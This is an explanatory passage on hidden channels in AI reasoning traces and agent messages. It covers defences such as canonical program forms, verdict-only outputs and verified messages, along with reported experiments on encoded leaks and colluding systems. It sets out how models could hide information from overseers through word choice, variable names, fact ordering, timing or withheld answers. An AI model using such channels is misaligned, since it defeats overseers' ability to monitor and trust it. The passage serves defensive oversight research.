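These results conflict with the 2023 ones less than they seem to. The nationality takes only one bit per summary, which fits within a limit of 2 bits per answer. Anwar and colleagues also planted their codes deliberately, and they note that codes that arise on their own in training may be messier and easier to destroy. A mathematics solution offers fewer ways to slant the facts than a loan summary, though the choice of which method to try first could still carry a signal.

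A paraphraser can also expose a code instead of destroying it. In another experiment, a model tracked coin flips using "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Anwar and colleagues trained a small paraphraser to make these traces as useful to an outside reader as they were to the model, and it nearly succeeded. The training required a task on which they could measure the difference in usefulness, so an overseer would need some idea of what the hidden information was for.

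### Putting a program in canonical form

For formal text, an ordinary program can do the rewriting, with no language model involved. For the van's Python program, it might follow these steps:

1. Delete comments, blank lines and optional spaces.
2. Put each definition on its own line, just before the line that first uses it.
3. Rename the variables `v1`, `v2` and so on, in order of appearance.
4. Print everything in one fixed layout.

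The result is:

```python
v1 = 9
v2 = 4
v3 = v1 - v2
v4 = 4
v5 = v3 + v4
v6 = 3
v7 = v5 - v6
v8 = 5
v9 = v7 - v8
print(v3, v5, v7, v9)
```

This still prints `5 9 6 1`, but the variable names no longer carry the estimated 27 bits. The original also began with five given numbers, which the model could have listed in 120 orders, enough to carry another 6.9 bits. Their order now carries none, and any message in the comments is gone.

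Python's rules determine what each line does, so it is possible to prove that consistently renaming the variables in a simple program like this one never changes the output, as long as no two variables end up with the same name. A single proof covers every such program. Swapping two lines is also safe if neither affects anything that the other uses or changes, and a program can check this. English has no rules that would let anyone prove that "job" can always replace "employment". Full Python allows some exceptions, such as code that looks up its own variable names, so an overseer who wants this guarantee should restrict traces to a simpler part of the language.

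A canonical form removes only the choices that its rules cover. The model could have written `sold_at_b + reach_b` instead of `reach_b + sold_at_b`, and removing that choice takes another rule. The model could also have added a litre in one line and subtracted it in the next. No program can decide in general whether two programs always give the same output, so no set of rules can catch every such difference in an unrestricted programming language. Padded Lean proofs pose the same problem.

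Names like `v7` are also harder for a model to work with, as single letters were for Codex. The model should therefore write with its own names, and these should be converted to canonical ones afterwards. The overseer can keep the original for review and pass on only the canonical version.

Some of these steps also work on prose. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a filter for agents' outgoing messages that first deletes invisible characters and puts structured fields in a fixed order. These changes don't harm legitimate messages, so the filter can make them every time before trying riskier ones, such as replacing synonyms. In the loan experiment, the strong paraphraser only weakened the first two codes, but a short script could have removed them by printing every heading and list in the same style.

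### Fixing the van's plan

The van's PDDL problem file lists 14 facts about the initial state. Their order doesn't affect the planner or the validator, but a model could arrange them in 14! ways, which is enough to hide 36.3 bits of information. Sorting the facts alphabetically reduces this capacity to zero.

The order of unloading needs a different kind of rule, because changing it changes the plan, not just how the plan is written. If the overseer requires the van to unload the parcels in numerical order, only one of the six valid plans remains, and the capacity falls from 2.58 bits to log₂ 1 = 0. If the model's plan lists the `unload` actions in another order, a program can sort them and run the validator again.

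The rule may still have a cost that the domain file leaves out, for example if parcel 3 is blocking the van's door.

### A test against a deliberate leak

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a canonical form against a sender trying to leak information. A small model read incident records and wrote short messages, and a program extracted from each message one of 16 routes for handling the incident. To leak a private bit from the record, the sender had the model write up to 16 ordinary messages and sent the first one that stood for the right bit under a fixed code. Every message sent was therefore one the model might have written anyway. A reader who knew the code recovered the bit in all 8,192 trials.

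Pandey and colleagues then passed on only the route, in a fixed form. The recipient made exactly the same decisions as before, but the reader could recover the private bit only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

The leak disappeared because the incident determines the correct route, leaving the sender nothing to choose. Limiting the number of possible outputs would not have been enough by itself, since a choice among 16 routes can carry 4 bits. About 1.4% of the routes were wrong, and a wrong route could still be a signal, so Pandey and colleagues could prove an upper limit of 0.028 bits per message rather than zero.

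The original messages also contained a short free-text summary, which the canonical form discarded. The recipient in this experiment didn't need it, but many real recipients would.

### Passing on only the verdict

The strictest approach withholds the trace and passes on only the checker's verdict. Suppose a person writes the Lean theorem about how much fuel can safely be bought for the van and asks a model to prove it. Lean checks the proof, the system deletes it, and the recipient learns only whether Lean accepted it. That is at most one bit of information, however long the proof was and whatever it contained. As with Metere's filter for agents' requests, the limit depends only on which outputs can get through, not on how the model behaves.

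The model also has limited control over this bit. It can withhold a proof it has found, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the checker has a bug.

The one-bit limit holds only if several other things are fixed. If the model can choose which theorem to prove, its choice can carry a message. Error messages and the time the model takes can carry one too. An early proposal of this kind, the blog post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, has the filter report the verdict after exactly ten minutes in every case. Without such a rule, a recipient who could distinguish eight delays might get 3 more bits.

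The same post proposes a way to get a whole proof out of yes-or-no answers. The user asks whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on. Once the answer is yes, the user asks whether a proof of that length begins with 0, then determines each remaining bit the same way. This should produce the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, which is a canonical form for proofs. The method takes about two questions per bit.

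However, the post's author later added that the scheme doesn't work. One objection in the comments was that the AI systems answering the questions could all withhold harmless proofs, so the search would end at a harmful one. An overseer who relies on verdicts must therefore consider the whole series of questions, because the bits they reveal add up and the model may plan across them.

Even when the question fully determines the answer, a model can still fail to give one, as *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* observes. In the van example, the model could signal by submitting no plan. The overseer could remove this signal by having a planner supply the same canonical plan whenever the model fails, but then there would be little reason to ask the model.

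A verdict is also no use to the van's driver, who needs the plan itself.

### When the model rereads its own trace

Passing on only the verdict doesn't work when the later reader is the model itself. A model that uses its trace as working memory records that the tank holds 9 litres on leaving B because the next step uses that number. If it got back only the word "accepted", it would have to work out the number again.

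The trace has to be converted to a canonical form during the reasoning, because by the end the model has already used the original wording. Roger and Greenblatt suggested paraphrasing a long chain of thought piece by piece, so that the model continues from the paraphrase. A system could do the same with typed steps by converting each step as soon as the model finishes it, discarding the model's stored calculations for the original wording, and letting the model continue from the canonical version. Any information hidden in the wording would then last for at most one step.

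Nobody seems to have tested this with formal traces. It would probably reduce accuracy, because the format is strict and the model would have to read names like `v7`. It also wouldn't stop hidden computation, since models can benefit from meaningless filler tokens and could presumably benefit from the extra positions in a canonical trace too.

### Verified messages between agents

In *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, Tailor (2026) built a system that applies canonical forms to messages between agents. A small program called the verifier checks each message before it can reach another agent. It requires approved field names and values in a fixed order, which removes choices such as whether to put `priority` before or after `status`, or whether to call the same action `report` or `notify`. The verifier also requires a record linking the message to earlier ones, and it can require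 a cryptographic proof that the sender followed the agreed procedure.

Agents can still hide information in their choice of plan. Tailor proves that if the rules allow *M* different plans and the agents can choose freely, their choice can carry log₂ *M* bits. To prevent this, a rule has to pick the plan, for instance by using a public random number that no agent controls.

Tailor measured leakage by how much better than chance a decoder could recover the hidden information. In the strictest tests, the decoder did no better than chance, and a separate estimate put the leakage at 0.0636 bits. In broader tests with open models, the decoder beat chance by 2.4 percentage points for summarising and 34.5 points for planning. This gap would be expected if choosing between plans is the main remaining channel for hidden information.

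Simpler defences gave these results in another comparison:

| Treatment of messages | Decoder's advantage over guessing |
|---|---|
| None | 31.5 points |
| Paraphrasing | 24.1 points |
| Fixed format, without proofs | 0 points |

Paraphrasing reduced the decoder's advantage slightly, while a fixed format alone reduced it to zero, so this comparison gives no evidence that the cryptographic proofs add anything. Tailor argues that the proofs matter against agents that adapt to the defence. In tests with such agents, the decoder's advantage stayed at or below 5 points, but the highest estimate of the leakage was 2.585 bits, so a weak decoder doesn't guarantee that little information got through.

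The proofs are also slow. With a proof for every message, the median delay was 27.53 seconds. When the system required a proof for only about one message in six, messages without one took 0.327 milliseconds. Half a minute may be acceptable for a report that nobody needs immediately, but not for agents that exchange hundreds of messages.

This is a preprint by a single author, and it deals with messages rather than reasoning traces. An agent can think in any form before it writes a message, whereas a model whose reasoning trace had to be in a canonical form would have to think in that form.

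### When one bit is enough to do harm

Reducing the capacity of hidden channels is an old idea in computer security. In 1973, Butler Lampson described a program that handles a customer's confidential data and might hide some of it in the amount on a bill. He suggested limiting how much information such a channel can carry if it can't be removed.

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that narrowing a hidden channel may not protect anyone from AI agents. Unlike an ordinary program, which has no reason to leak the most damaging part of the data, a capable agent can look for the one fact that would do the most harm and use the whole channel to send it. The agent and the recipient don't need to agree on that fact beforehand if the recipient knows enough about the world to expect the same choice. For example, if a thief would benefit most from knowing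 whether a van is carrying cash, a model and a recipient working for the thief could both see this, and a single bit would be enough to send the answer.

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity also limits harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender isn't strategic, meaning that it won't pick out the most harmful information to send.
- The sender and the recipient don't share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
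- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The third condition is easy to meet when the harm requires many bits. One bit of a random 256-bit encryption key is almost useless to a thief, so a low limit protects the key as long as the agents can't send many messages. But a yes-or-no fact has an entropy of at most one bit, and if one van in a hundred carries cash, whether a given van does has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. A verdict can carry a full bit, so passing on only a verdict doesn't meet the condition in either case. Schroeder de Witt concludes that against a strategic sender, the overseer would have to remove the channel for such a fact, not just reduce its capacity.

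A fixed rule for ordering the van's parcels removes that channel. Where some choice has to remain, Schroeder de Witt recommends designing the system so that even a successful signal can't do unacceptable harm. For the van, that could mean giving the plan only to software that can carry out the listed actions but can't contact anyone else. Even if that software received a signal that there is cash on board, it couldn't pass it on to the thief.
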